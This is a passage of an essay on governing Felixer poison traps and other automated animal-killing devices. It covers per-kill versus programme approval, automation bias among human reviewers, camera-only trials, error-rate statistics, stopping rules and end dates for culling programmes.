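| Fish | Realistic possibility; scientists disagree | Often thousands in a catch | Possible suffering; high for protected species | Seldom practical for a large catch | Demand a quick death and a way to return protected fish alive |
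| Crabs and octopuses | Strong for octopuses and true crabs; thinner for many relatives | From a few octopuses to hundreds of billions of farmed shrimps a year | Probable suffering; high for rare species | Practical for small numbers, but no remedy for a slow death | Demand evidence that the method kills quickly |
| Insects | Realistic possibility for adults; less evidence for larvae | Thousands to many millions | Low for most single insects; high in total if the device hits pollinators | Impractical, with little benefit for welfare | Test the device on harmless species, limit total deaths and compare it with pesticides |
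| Starfish | Very little | Up to 200 per robot in eight hours | Low as far as anyone knows, unless the species is rare | Practical, and most useful while testing the software | Verify accuracy first, then monitor the coral and the causes of outbreaks |

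## Choosing between approval of each kill and of a programme

An agency that has considered the species and the numbers involved must still decide what a person will do when an animal arrives. The person could kill the animal, approve the kill from a picture, or watch the device and stop it if necessary. The device could also kill without anyone overseeing it at the time, under a programme that a committee approved months earlier.

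| Arrangement | What the person sees | How long she has | What she can prevent |
|---|---|---|---|
| A person kills | The animal and its surroundings | As long as the animal stays in view | Wrong targets, bad shots, orphaned young and slow deaths from wounds |
| A person confirms each kill by image | A photograph or live video | Seconds if the animal is passing; minutes or hours if bait or a cage keeps it there | Mistakes that are visible in the picture |
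| A device acts while a person can interrupt | Live video or an alert | Whatever delay the makers allow | Mistakes she notices in time, and repeats of a fault |
| A device acts under programme approval alone | Test results beforehand and photographs afterwards | Weeks | Kinds of mistake that testing reveals, but not a particular mistake on the night |

A person watching a screen may have to confirm each kill, or only to interrupt a machine that will otherwise kill. If she falls asleep or loses her signal, the animal lives only if the machine needed her confirmation.

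### Where the time comes from

A Felixer fires at a cat as it walks past. If the cat moves at a metre a second and the camera covers three metres, the cat is in view for three seconds. Sending the picture to a reviewer's phone uses up some of that time, so nobody could reliably confirm the kill. To give the reviewer more time, an agency needs a device that keeps the animal there.

When American trappers catch wild pigs with remotely operated traps, people decide on both the capture and the killing. *Trap evaluation to optimize wild pig removal efforts in remote settings* (Lavelle, Snow and colleagues, 2025) describes "smart" traps, which let a trapper watch a pen on live video and drop the gate by phone. Bait keeps the pigs in the pen, so the trapper has time to study the group and can wait until all of it is inside, as National Hog Farmer's *USDA researchers use smart technology to trap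 feral swine herds* (2022) explains. If a deer wanders in, the trapper can leave the gate open so that it can walk out. Once the pigs are caught, someone goes to the trap and shoots them.

Approving each kill remotely takes a lot of staff time and needs mobile coverage. Lavelle's team had no coverage in the Hawaiian forest where they worked, so they used traps that the pigs triggered and nets that the pigs could enter but not leave. They removed 435 pigs, at about 1.1 per hour of work, compared with 0.14 to 0.9 in other trapping studies. They attribute part of the difference to the hours that people spend watching remotely operated traps. The comparison is rough, because the Hawaiian pigs were numerous and lived inside a fence. The fence also made human review less necessary, since pigs were the only hoofed animals inside it.

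A cage that closes by itself and then sends a picture gives the reviewer hours to decide, but the animal is confined while it waits. Whether the picture shortens or lengthens that wait depends on what the cage replaces and how soon the reviewer responds. Suppose a cat enters at two in the morning. If staff check the trap at eight, it waits six hours. If the picture wakes a reviewer who can open the gate or trigger a quick killing mechanism remotely, it might wait ten minutes. But if the reviewer starts work at eight, the cat still waits six hours, and compared with a trap that would have killed it at once, the approval requirement causes all the distress of that wait.

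A trapper on the spot can at least calm the animal, which a reviewer at a desk can't do. Lavelle's team wrapped their traps in fabric to keep the pigs quiet before shooting them. An agency could limit the harm by programming the cage to open if nobody answers within a set time, such as half an hour. Some cats would escape, but no animal would stay confined longer than that waiting for a reviewer to answer.

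### Automation bias and Green's critique

A reviewer with plenty of time may still approve kills too readily. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) defines automation bias as the tendency to rely too much on automated outputs and to discount information that contradicts them. For example, a ranger shown a blurred image of an animal labelled "cat" may take it for a cat because of the label.

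*The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (Green, 2021, revised 2022) surveys 41 policies that require people to oversee algorithms. Green argues that the policies assume people can do this well, while the evidence suggests they cannot. Requiring oversight can then do harm, because it makes a flawed tool look safe enough to adopt and shifts blame for its failures onto the operator. Green thinks an agency with a flawed algorithm should improve it or stop using it. American policymakers have not taken this advice. According to *AI Efficiency Can Undermine Accountability Even With Humans in the Loop* (Spatola, 2026), keeping a human in the loop is quickly becoming their default safeguard for AI in government.

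Many government algorithms make predictions that no operator can check at the time, such as whether a defendant will commit another crime. Identifying an animal is easier, because a clear picture may be enough. So Green's critique applies to a device like the Felixer only if people also miss a machine's mistakes when they can see the evidence.

### How often reviewers catch mistakes

*Warning people about the risk of AI error mitigates human acquisition of AI bias* (Vicente and Matute, 2026) describes experiments in which participants judged whether dark or light cells were more numerous in pictures of invented tissue samples. A simulated AI labelled 60 pictures and got ten wrong, always pictures of the same kind, much as older Felixers kept mistaking Tasmanian devils for cats. In the third experiment, people working without the AI misclassified 4 per cent of the pictures that the AI got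 wrong. People who saw its labels misclassified 35 per cent, or 32 per cent if the researchers had warned them that AI makes mistakes, so they caught only about two-thirds of the AI's errors.

A more specific warning seems to work better. In the first experiment, participants who read that 20 per cent of the recommendations were wrong misclassified 13 per cent of these pictures, compared with 29 per cent for those who read nothing about accuracy. The difference was clear only in the second half of the AI-assisted task, when the uninformed group had begun to trust the AI more.

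In the third experiment, more than four in five of the AI-assisted participants said they had noticed mistakes. These participants estimated the error rate at about 20 per cent, close to the true figure of 17, but knowing how often the AI was wrong did not reliably help them recognise which labels to reject. Some kept making the AI's mistakes after the researchers switched it off. Those who had received no warning then misclassified 24 per cent of the kind of picture it had mislabelled, against 6 per cent for people who had never seen its labels. A ranger who reviews a device's proposals may likewise learn to repeat its errors, so someone else should audit the device's photographs.

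*What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) reports a military experiment in which 236 cadets at West Point, the US military academy, and 702 members of the public of similar age and education had a few seconds to identify an aircraft as friendly or hostile. After answering, they saw advice from an AI or a human analyst and could change their answer. On the easier pictures, the estimated chance of following wrong AI advice was 8.3 per cent for cadets and 18.2 per cent for the public. Training may explain the difference, but the cadets also took the test three years after the public and knew more about AI.

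In both groups, people failed to switch to correct advice far more often than they followed wrong advice. A cautious reviewer could therefore block many correct kills. The experiment also could not test whether people notice a mistake when nothing prompts them, so it offers little guidance on systems where a person must interrupt the machine to stop a kill.

People do much worse with harder pictures. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in medicine, describes an experiment in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions from a simulated AI. The AI first made ten correct suggestions in a row to establish its credibility, then was wrong on 12 of the last 40 mammograms. The radiologists rated about 80 per cent of the mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right. When it was wrong, very experienced radiologists got 45.5 per cent right and inexperienced ones 19.8 per cent.

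*Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counted nine studies that found automation bias and four that did not. The bias was much weaker, or absent, when experts did tasks that matched their real work, so rangers may be less prone to it. But wildlife cameras often take poor pictures at night, and *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, another medical review, reports that people defer to a machine more when its output is harder to check. A trained ranger would probably catch most mistakes in clear daylight pictures and far fewer in dim ones. Nobody in these studies reviewed wildlife photographs, so an agency would have to measure how well its own reviewers catch mistakes.

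Mixing pictures of known non-target animals into the queue could show how often a reviewer catches the device's mistakes. If she rejects 18 of 20 planted wallabies, her estimated catch rate is 90 per cent, although the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 68 to 99 per cent. Planted pictures would also remind her that some proposals are wrong. Asking her to name the animal before she sees the device's label might help too, though a reviewer who receives only proposed kills already knows that the device classified the animal as a target.

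The design of the approval screen also affects how many errors reviewers catch. In *Bias in the Loop* (Beck, Eckman and colleagues, 2025), 2,784 people checked an AI's readings of emissions figures in company reports. They accepted more wrong readings when rejecting one meant extra work, and bonus payments made no consistent difference. People who were sceptical of AI caught more errors. An agency is therefore likely to get more wrong kills if its reviewers must fill in a form to reject a kill but not to approve one.

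### Seventy-five proposed kills

Suppose a device uses bait or a cage, so a reviewer has time to check each proposed kill. In a season it proposes 60 correct kills and 15 wrong ones, figures that match the upper error limit from the Felixer's desert paddock trial. One reviewer stops 90 per cent of the wrong kills and another stops 30 per cent. Both allow 95 per cent of the correct ones.

| Arrangement | Correct kills | Wrong kills | Wrong kills per 100 correct |
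|---|---|---|---|
| No reviewer | 60 | 15 | 25 |
| Reviewer who stops 90% of wrong kills | 57 | 1.5 | 2.6 |
| Reviewer who stops 30% of wrong kills | 57 | 10.5 | 18.4 |
| Device with half the errors, no reviewer | 60 | 7.5 | 12.5 |

The good reviewer saves 13.5 animals and the poor one 4.5. Each also lets three cats go, although a device may have another chance to kill them. The experiments suggest that the good reviewer's 90 per cent is possible but optimistic, and that a reviewer working from unclear pictures could do as badly as 30 per cent.

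At two minutes each, 75 reviews take two and a half hours, but the reviewer spends far longer waiting for them. If the device runs for 90 nights and somebody has to be on call for ten hours each night, the agency pays for 900 hours, or about 67 for each animal the good reviewer saves and 200 for each animal the poor one saves. If one person covered ten similar devices, the hours per animal saved would fall to a tenth, so confirmation makes more sense for a large network than for a single device.

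The agency could instead spend the same 900 hours labelling photographs to retrain the classifier, running a longer camera-only trial or moving devices away from wallaby paths. This work would have to remove more than 30 per cent of the device's errors to leave fewer wrong kills than the poor reviewer does, and more than 90 per cent to leave fewer than the good reviewer. A successful improvement lasts into later seasons, while the agency has to repeat the reviewing every year. But the agency can't be sure that retraining will work, whereas it can test a reviewer before the season starts. Reviewing for one season and using the rejected pictures to improve the device might be better than either alone.

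Confirmation becomes less valuable as the device improves. At the error rate from the longer desert trial, the device would propose only three or four wrong kills. A reviewer who caught 90 per cent of them would still spend 900 hours, and would save about three animals and let about three cats go. She would probably catch a smaller share of the errors. Kahn and her co-authors cite an earlier review which found that people miss more of a machine's errors when it is consistently accurate than when its accuracy varies.

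### Confirming a kill that nobody would stop

Someone could accept all these figures and still want a person to confirm each kill. Suppose a reviewer looks carefully at 60 pictures and rightly approves every one. The same cats die as would have died without her. A defender of individual approval can say that her review was still worthwhile, because the agency has permission to kill cats for a reason, and she has checked that the reason applies to each one. A committee can establish only that killing cats at this site generally protects the marsupials. On this view, acting on the reason includes checking that it applies to each animal, just as a doctor should examine a patient before operating even if the referral is almost certainly right.

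This argument requires a reviewer who knows enough to judge whether the reason for killing applies to a particular cat. It does not depend on the cat feeling insulted or the reviewer feeling distressed. If she sees only a photograph of a cat, she can't judge whether that cat hunts the marsupials, so her approval confirms only that the animal is a cat, which the classifier had already determined. She would need something like a file of earlier sightings of that same cat at the colony. Confirmation without such information is hard to justify on these grounds. An agency that takes the argument seriously therefore has to provide that information, and to accept that the money spent on staff time could have paid for fencing.

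### A programme as a human judgement

Defenders of programme approval can reply that people exercise judgement when they set the rules for a device, and often judge better then than when they review each kill. A committee has weeks to question the manufacturer, hear from neighbours and ask whether the marsupials are recovering. A reviewer woken at three in the morning has one picture, which cannot show her that more cats are arriving from outside or that foxes are doing most of the damage.

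*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) gives two conditions for human control. "Tracking" requires the system's behaviour to respond to people's reasons. "Tracing" requires that the behaviour can be followed back to a person who understood the system and could influence it. Neither condition requires anyone to approve each act. A device meets the first if it spares the animals that people want to spare and stays off when they have reason not to kill, such as during the breeding season. It meets the second if a named person understood its known errors and could change its settings or withdraw it.

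Green's proposal also supports approval of a programme. An agency would have to justify using the algorithm and give evidence that any human oversight it relies on works. The public would review that justification before the agency could go ahead.

The weakness of programme approval is that a device cannot respond to a reason for sparing an animal that nobody anticipated, such as a collar on a stray pet. Committees can also defer to machines. Members who accept a manufacturer's error rate without asking which animals it tested make much the same mistake as a reviewer who accepts a device's label "cat" without checking it. Programme approval therefore provides enough human judgement only if the committee examined the evidence properly and people can foresee most of the reasons for sparing an animal at that site.

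### When each arrangement is better

A person should do the killing where a competent shooter can reach the animals and see them well, particularly if there are few animals and some may have owners or dependent young. The shooter can also finish off an animal she has wounded, which the other arrangements provide for only if somebody is nearby. These advantages matter little in thick forest, where she would rarely get a shot.

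Having a person confirm each kill from an image suits baited pens and cages, because the animals stay long enough for someone to look. It is most useful where the device often confuses the target with a vulnerable species but a person can easily tell them apart in a photograph. The agency also needs a reliable signal, a reviewer whose rate of catching the device's errors has been measured, and a rule against killing when the picture is unclear. Confirmation is worth having while the device is new and its errors are unknown, even if the agency plans to drop it later.

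An off switch will seldom save a single animal, but it can stop a series of failures, such as when a drone starts following the wrong herd or a slaughter line breaks down with birds on it. Supervision with an off switch therefore suits machines that kill many animals in succession, provided the supervisor is close enough to act and is allowed to stop the work.

Programme approval alone is the better choice when animals pass too quickly for anyone to confirm the kill, trials have shown a low error rate for every vulnerable species at the site, and pets are unlikely to get in. A Felixer on a fenced reserve without devils or dogs could meet these conditions. The case for programme approval alone is stronger if the agency would otherwise lay poison bait. If the device is not accurate enough and no reviewer could answer in time, the agency should leave it in camera-only mode or choose another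 method.

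## Conditions for unattended killing and reasons to stop it

If a committee allows Felixers to kill cats on a reserve without a person confirming each kill, nobody will be there to stop a kill when something looks wrong. The committee therefore has to decide in advance what would count as wrong and who will act on it.

### Whether looking after the machine is enough

Reardon-Smith, an anthropologist, found that users generally spend months training the Felixer's classifier at each new site to keep it from making errors such as firing at koalas and lambs, as earlier models did outside the desert. A national parks employee told her that "everyone wants the output, but no one wants to train the algorithm". She concludes that the device works only because skilled people keep adjusting it, and is far from "set and forget".

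She is right that people remain involved, but this kind of involvement does not address every moral concern. Someone concerned about accuracy should be largely satisfied, because training and careful siting reduce errors. Heyns wants a person to consider whether the killing is necessary, and a ranger levelling the ground for the lasers is not doing that. Accountability requires someone who understands the device and can influence what it does. The ranger probably understands it better than anyone on the committee, but she can influence it only if she is allowed to switch it off.

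A committee can give her that authority and ask for her evidence whenever the programme is up for renewal. The committee should not rely on her alone, because someone who has spent months getting a machine to work may be slow to conclude that it should not be running.

### The camera-only trial

Australian users must run a device in camera-only mode for at least two weeks before loading poison, according to *Feral cat management tool*, a guidance page for land managers. They may not arm it if its error rate exceeded the regulator's limit of 0.5 per cent. Western Australia requires four weeks, and users there must send the results to a government risk assessor before buying the poison, according to *Felixer grooming traps* (WA Feral Cat Working Group, 2023).

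Two weeks is too short to show much about a device's error rate. In one camera-only trial in the jarrah forest, Wayne and colleagues recorded 1,955 non-target animals in 533 device nights, or 3.7 per device night. At that rate, one device would record about 51 in two weeks. If it wrongly identified 2 per cent of them as targets, four times the limit, it would still have a 36 per cent chance of making no errors in that time.

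If the committee wants evidence that the error rate is below 1 in 1,000, it needs about 3,000 consecutive encounters without an error, by the rule of three. Eight devices in the jarrah forest would take about 15 weeks to reach that number, so the several months that rangers allow are much closer to what is needed than the legal minimum is. Natural Resources Kangaroo Island's *Successful toxic trial of grooming traps complete* reports that six devices on a farm met non-target animals more than 1,300 times without firing. Even that good result falls short, because it supports an upper limit of about 1 in 430.

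The encounters also have to be independent. The *Felixer™ – Numbat Safety Trial Report* counts 793 encounters with numbats, small striped marsupials, but each numbat spent at least four days in a pen with a device, so the total mostly shows how the device responded to the same animals repeatedly.

A low overall error rate can hide a high error rate for one species. In the long Strzelecki Desert trial reported in *Operational field trialling of Felixer™ grooming traps*, the devices made errors in 0.06 per cent of encounters, but those encounters included thousands of mice, vehicles and pieces of windblown debris. On the standard setting, the devices fired at 2.25 per cent of passing kangaroos. The kangaroos were probably unharmed, because an average female red kangaroo would have to swallow about ten cartridges of gel to reach the dose that kills half of such animals, but the same error rate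 might harm a more vulnerable species.

The committee should therefore list the vulnerable species before the trial and set a limit for each. DBCA, Western Australia's conservation department, singled out the endangered northern quoll because it is shaped like a cat and 1080 can kill it. If a species is too rare for the devices to encounter 3,000 times, nobody can show that their error rate for it is below 1 in 1,000. The agency then has to keep the devices away from where it lives or show that the dose would not harm it.

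### Place, season and the number of cartridges

Moving a device a short distance can change its error rate. Wayne and colleagues deliberately put four camera-only devices beside thickets used by tammar wallabies, and the devices wrongly identified 2 of 133 non-target animals as targets (1.5 per cent). At the team's main site for the same setting, the devices misidentified 2 of 1,955 (0.1 per cent). Both rates exclude errors with species the regulator exempts. An approval should therefore name the exact positions of the devices as well as the reserve.

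Limits on when devices operate have a similar purpose. Wayne's team suggests switching them off around dawn and dusk in summer and autumn, when tammars are most active. *Feral cat management tool* tells users not to arm Felixers in areas that protect dingoes while the dingoes are having pups. PestSmart's *NATSOP-CAT003 National Standard Operating Procedure* already restricts cat trapping outside towns to late autumn and early winter, partly because traps then catch fewer other animals. However, the devices may be hard to power in the season that is safest for wildlife. Under the jarrah trees, solar panels had trouble keeping the batteries charged between May and July.

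Pets need separate protection. Owners can fit them with Bluetooth tags that deactivate a nearby Felixer. *An assessment of the Felixer feral cat grooming trap* (Bettink, Townsend and Durack, 2023) reports the first field test of these tags. A tag is useful only if the owner knows about the device. In New South Wales, the EPA's *Pesticide Control (1080 Felixer Cartridge) Order 2022* (2022) requires users to warn every landholder within a kilometre at least 72 hours beforehand and to repeat the warning every six months.

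The number of cartridges limits how much harm a faulty device can do between visits. A Felixer can hold 20, but the regulator normally allows ten, so after ten shots it cannot poison anything until someone reloads it. A committee could allow only two or three at a new site. The user would have to make sure the device stops when the cartridges run out. In the Strzelecki trial, cats escaped on 18 occasions because staff had not loaded enough cartridges, and each time the machine made a loud noise without releasing any gel. One male with a tracking collar stayed in the area for another nine months, sometimes close to Felixers, but none photographed him again.

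### When to stop firing

A device that passes its trial may still do badly once it is armed. Suppose the committee permits one false firing in 1,000 encounters, and the devices make three in the first 500. At the permitted rate, the expected number is 0.5. The Poisson distribution, a standard formula for counts of rare independent events, gives the probability of three or more:

P(3 or more) = 1 − e^(−0.5) × (1 + 0.5 + 0.5²/2) ≈ 0.014

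A device that met the standard would perform this badly only about 1.4 per cent of the time. That is low enough that the agency should stop firing and investigate, although it is not the probability that this particular device meets the standard. Returning to camera-only mode has little downside except that the device will not fire at cats that pass in the meantime.

The same rule is less good at detecting a moderately bad device, as the table shows.

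| True rate of false firings | Expected number in 500 encounters | Chance of three or more |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 (permitted) | 0.5 | 1.4% |
| 2 in 1,000 | 1 | 8% |
| 5 in 1,000 | 2.5 | 46% |
| 10 in 1,000 | 5 | 88% |

A device that is five times worse than permitted would probably get through its first 500 encounters without triggering the rule. Applying the rule to each new block of 500 would catch more bad devices, but a device that met the standard would then have about a 13 per cent chance of being stopped needlessly at least once in ten blocks, which seems acceptable. The committee also needs a stricter rule for the worst mistakes. One firing at a pet, or at an endangered animal that a single cartridge could kill, should be enough to stop the device.

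Before anyone rearms a device, the agency should find the cause of the problem and repeat the camera-only trial. The cause may be simple. In the Strzelecki trial, devices fired at only one bilby, which was crossing ground that staff had dragged smooth to look for cat tracks. The dragging had altered the surface in front of the sensors.

These rules work only if someone looks at the photographs in time. Arid Recovery's *Thylation grant gets more Felixers out* describes how staff periodically visit a device, swap its memory stick and upload the data before they can classify the pictures. The reserve values Felixers partly because staff don't have to drive to remote stretches of fence every day. But eight devices in the jarrah forest would have about 500 encounters in 17 nights, so with monthly visits the third false firing could be weeks old before anybody counted it. The committee should set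 the interval between visits with the stopping rule in mind.

It should also name a person who can halt the programme without asking permission, and a deputy for when she is away. The New South Wales order requires a contact in the notice to neighbours, but a public authority's contact may be someone who can only provide information. If a ranger has to drive three hours to switch a device off, the named person cannot stop it sooner.

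### Photographs, bodies and a second opinion

The device should keep a photograph of every firing and should not fire if its camera or flash has failed. In the jarrah forest, the team lost 83 device nights to a fault that left night pictures unlit.

The Strzelecki researchers tracked nine cats with satellite collars after a device fired at them. Six died and three survived, at least two of them because a fault had stopped the gel from reaching them. The bodies lay 230 to 700 metres from the device. Three of the dead cats had no visible gel on their fur, and only laboratory tests confirmed the poisoning.

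Searching for a body after every firing would therefore be a great deal of work, because a circle with a radius of 700 metres covers about 154 hectares and a searcher might not recognise a poisoned cat. It is more practical to collar a sample of cats, and to search promptly after any firing at a non-target animal or something nobody can identify. The agency should also avoid reporting firings as kills, because at least 24 of the 190 firings at cats in the main part of the trial did not kill the cat.

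Someone from outside the programme should check the staff's identifications. The Strzelecki devices recorded 17,425 encounters in 30 months but fired only 304 times, so the reviewer could look at every firing and a random sample of the other pictures. The sample matters because staff may have counted debris as animals or labelled difficult pictures "unknown". The reviewer should identify each animal before seeing the device's label or the staff's.

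### After a software update

The Strzelecki devices received 11 software upgrades in 30 months, or about one every 12 weeks. If every upgrade required another 3,000 encounters in camera-only mode, eight devices in the jarrah forest would need 15 weeks each time and might never be armed. But if no upgrade required a new test, the committee's approval would soon apply to software that nobody had tested at the site.

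A workable condition would treat repairs differently from changes to the target profile. An upgrade that only improves battery charging needs a brief check that identification still works as before. An upgrade that changes how the device identifies animals needs renewed approval and a new trial. Before that, the manufacturer could run the new classifier on photographs already taken at the site and reject it if it did worse than the current one. The agency could also keep the same version for a whole season, as long as it switched the devices back to camera-only mode if anyone found a fault in identification. Because staff may install upgrades during ordinary maintenance, the ranger needs written consent before changing the software on an armed device.

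A new model's lack of false firings can be weak evidence that it is better than older ones. The Strzelecki team's Felixers with the image classifier made no false firings in 601 nights, while the older models made 11 in 4,723. If the new model were no better, and animals passed it equally often, the expected number of false firings in 601 nights would be 1.4, with about a one in four chance of none.

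### An end date tied to the result

The NSW EPA requires users to remove all cartridges when a programme finishes, and limits a contractor's authorisation from a landholder to 12 months. But the order remains in force until someone revokes it, and it does not require evidence that the killing has helped any native animal. In Western Australia, users need no animal ethics approval to kill cats for management, according to the WA Feral Cat Working Group, but anyone using a Felixer for research must seek advice from an ethics committee. A short experiment may therefore receive more ethical scrutiny than a programme that lasts years.

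An end date is easiest to set inside a well-fenced area. At the Strzelecki site, a Felixer achieved its purpose by killing a cat 30 days after staff detected it in a fenced refuge. In open country, the committee could approve two years of killing and specify how much the marsupials must increase by then compared with a similar site without devices. The comparison is necessary because rain or a change in food could raise or lower their numbers at both sites. If the increase does not occur, the approval should lapse.

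Even if the devices succeed, cats may return within weeks after they are removed. The committee would then have to decide whether it is willing to approve killing with no foreseeable end, and whether another method would now be better. At the Strzelecki site, removing a cat with Felixers cost an estimated A$274 in one month and A$597 in another, while removing one with a professional shooter cost A$299 on one visit and A$571 on another. Cost was therefore no reason to prefer the machines there, although they could run all year in any weather.

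### How failure shows

If searchers find fewer bodies than they expect, cats may be surviving. One collared male in the Strzelecki trial escaped two firings by a faulty device in 2022. Another device fired at him that August, and he disappeared from the cameras for more than a year. He could reasonably have been presumed dead until a camera photographed him in February 2024. He died only after a fourth firing that May. Scavengers may also be removing bodies, in which case someone needs to find out whether the poison is harming them.

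An animal can be poisoned by eating a dead cat without ever passing the device, so a fall in the number of native animals can be a warning even if no photograph shows a false firing. Scavengers could reach the Strzelecki carcasses, and the researchers call for tests of how much 1080 remains in and on them. If scavengers become scarcer around the devices but not at a comparison site, the agency should stop firing until it knows why.

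Falling review effort is easier to measure. The agency can track how many days pass between a firing and its review, and what share of pictures staff label "unknown". Review takes a lot of work. The Strzelecki team's 30 monitoring cameras took 3.5 million photographs, and the team decided against a denser network because it could not have processed the extra pictures in time. Reardon-Smith also reports that people who believe a species is close to extinction tend to put their effort into action rather than research. The committee could require devices to return to camera-only mode whenever review falls more than a set number of days behind, so that the killing does not continue while the checks lapse.

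The hardest failure to notice is when the devices kill cats as designed but the marsupials don't recover, either because new cats replace the dead ones or because something else is causing the decline. This could continue for years, with every photograph showing a correct target and the error rate staying low. An agency can detect the problem only by counting the marsupials, so if it stops counting them, it should also stop the devices.
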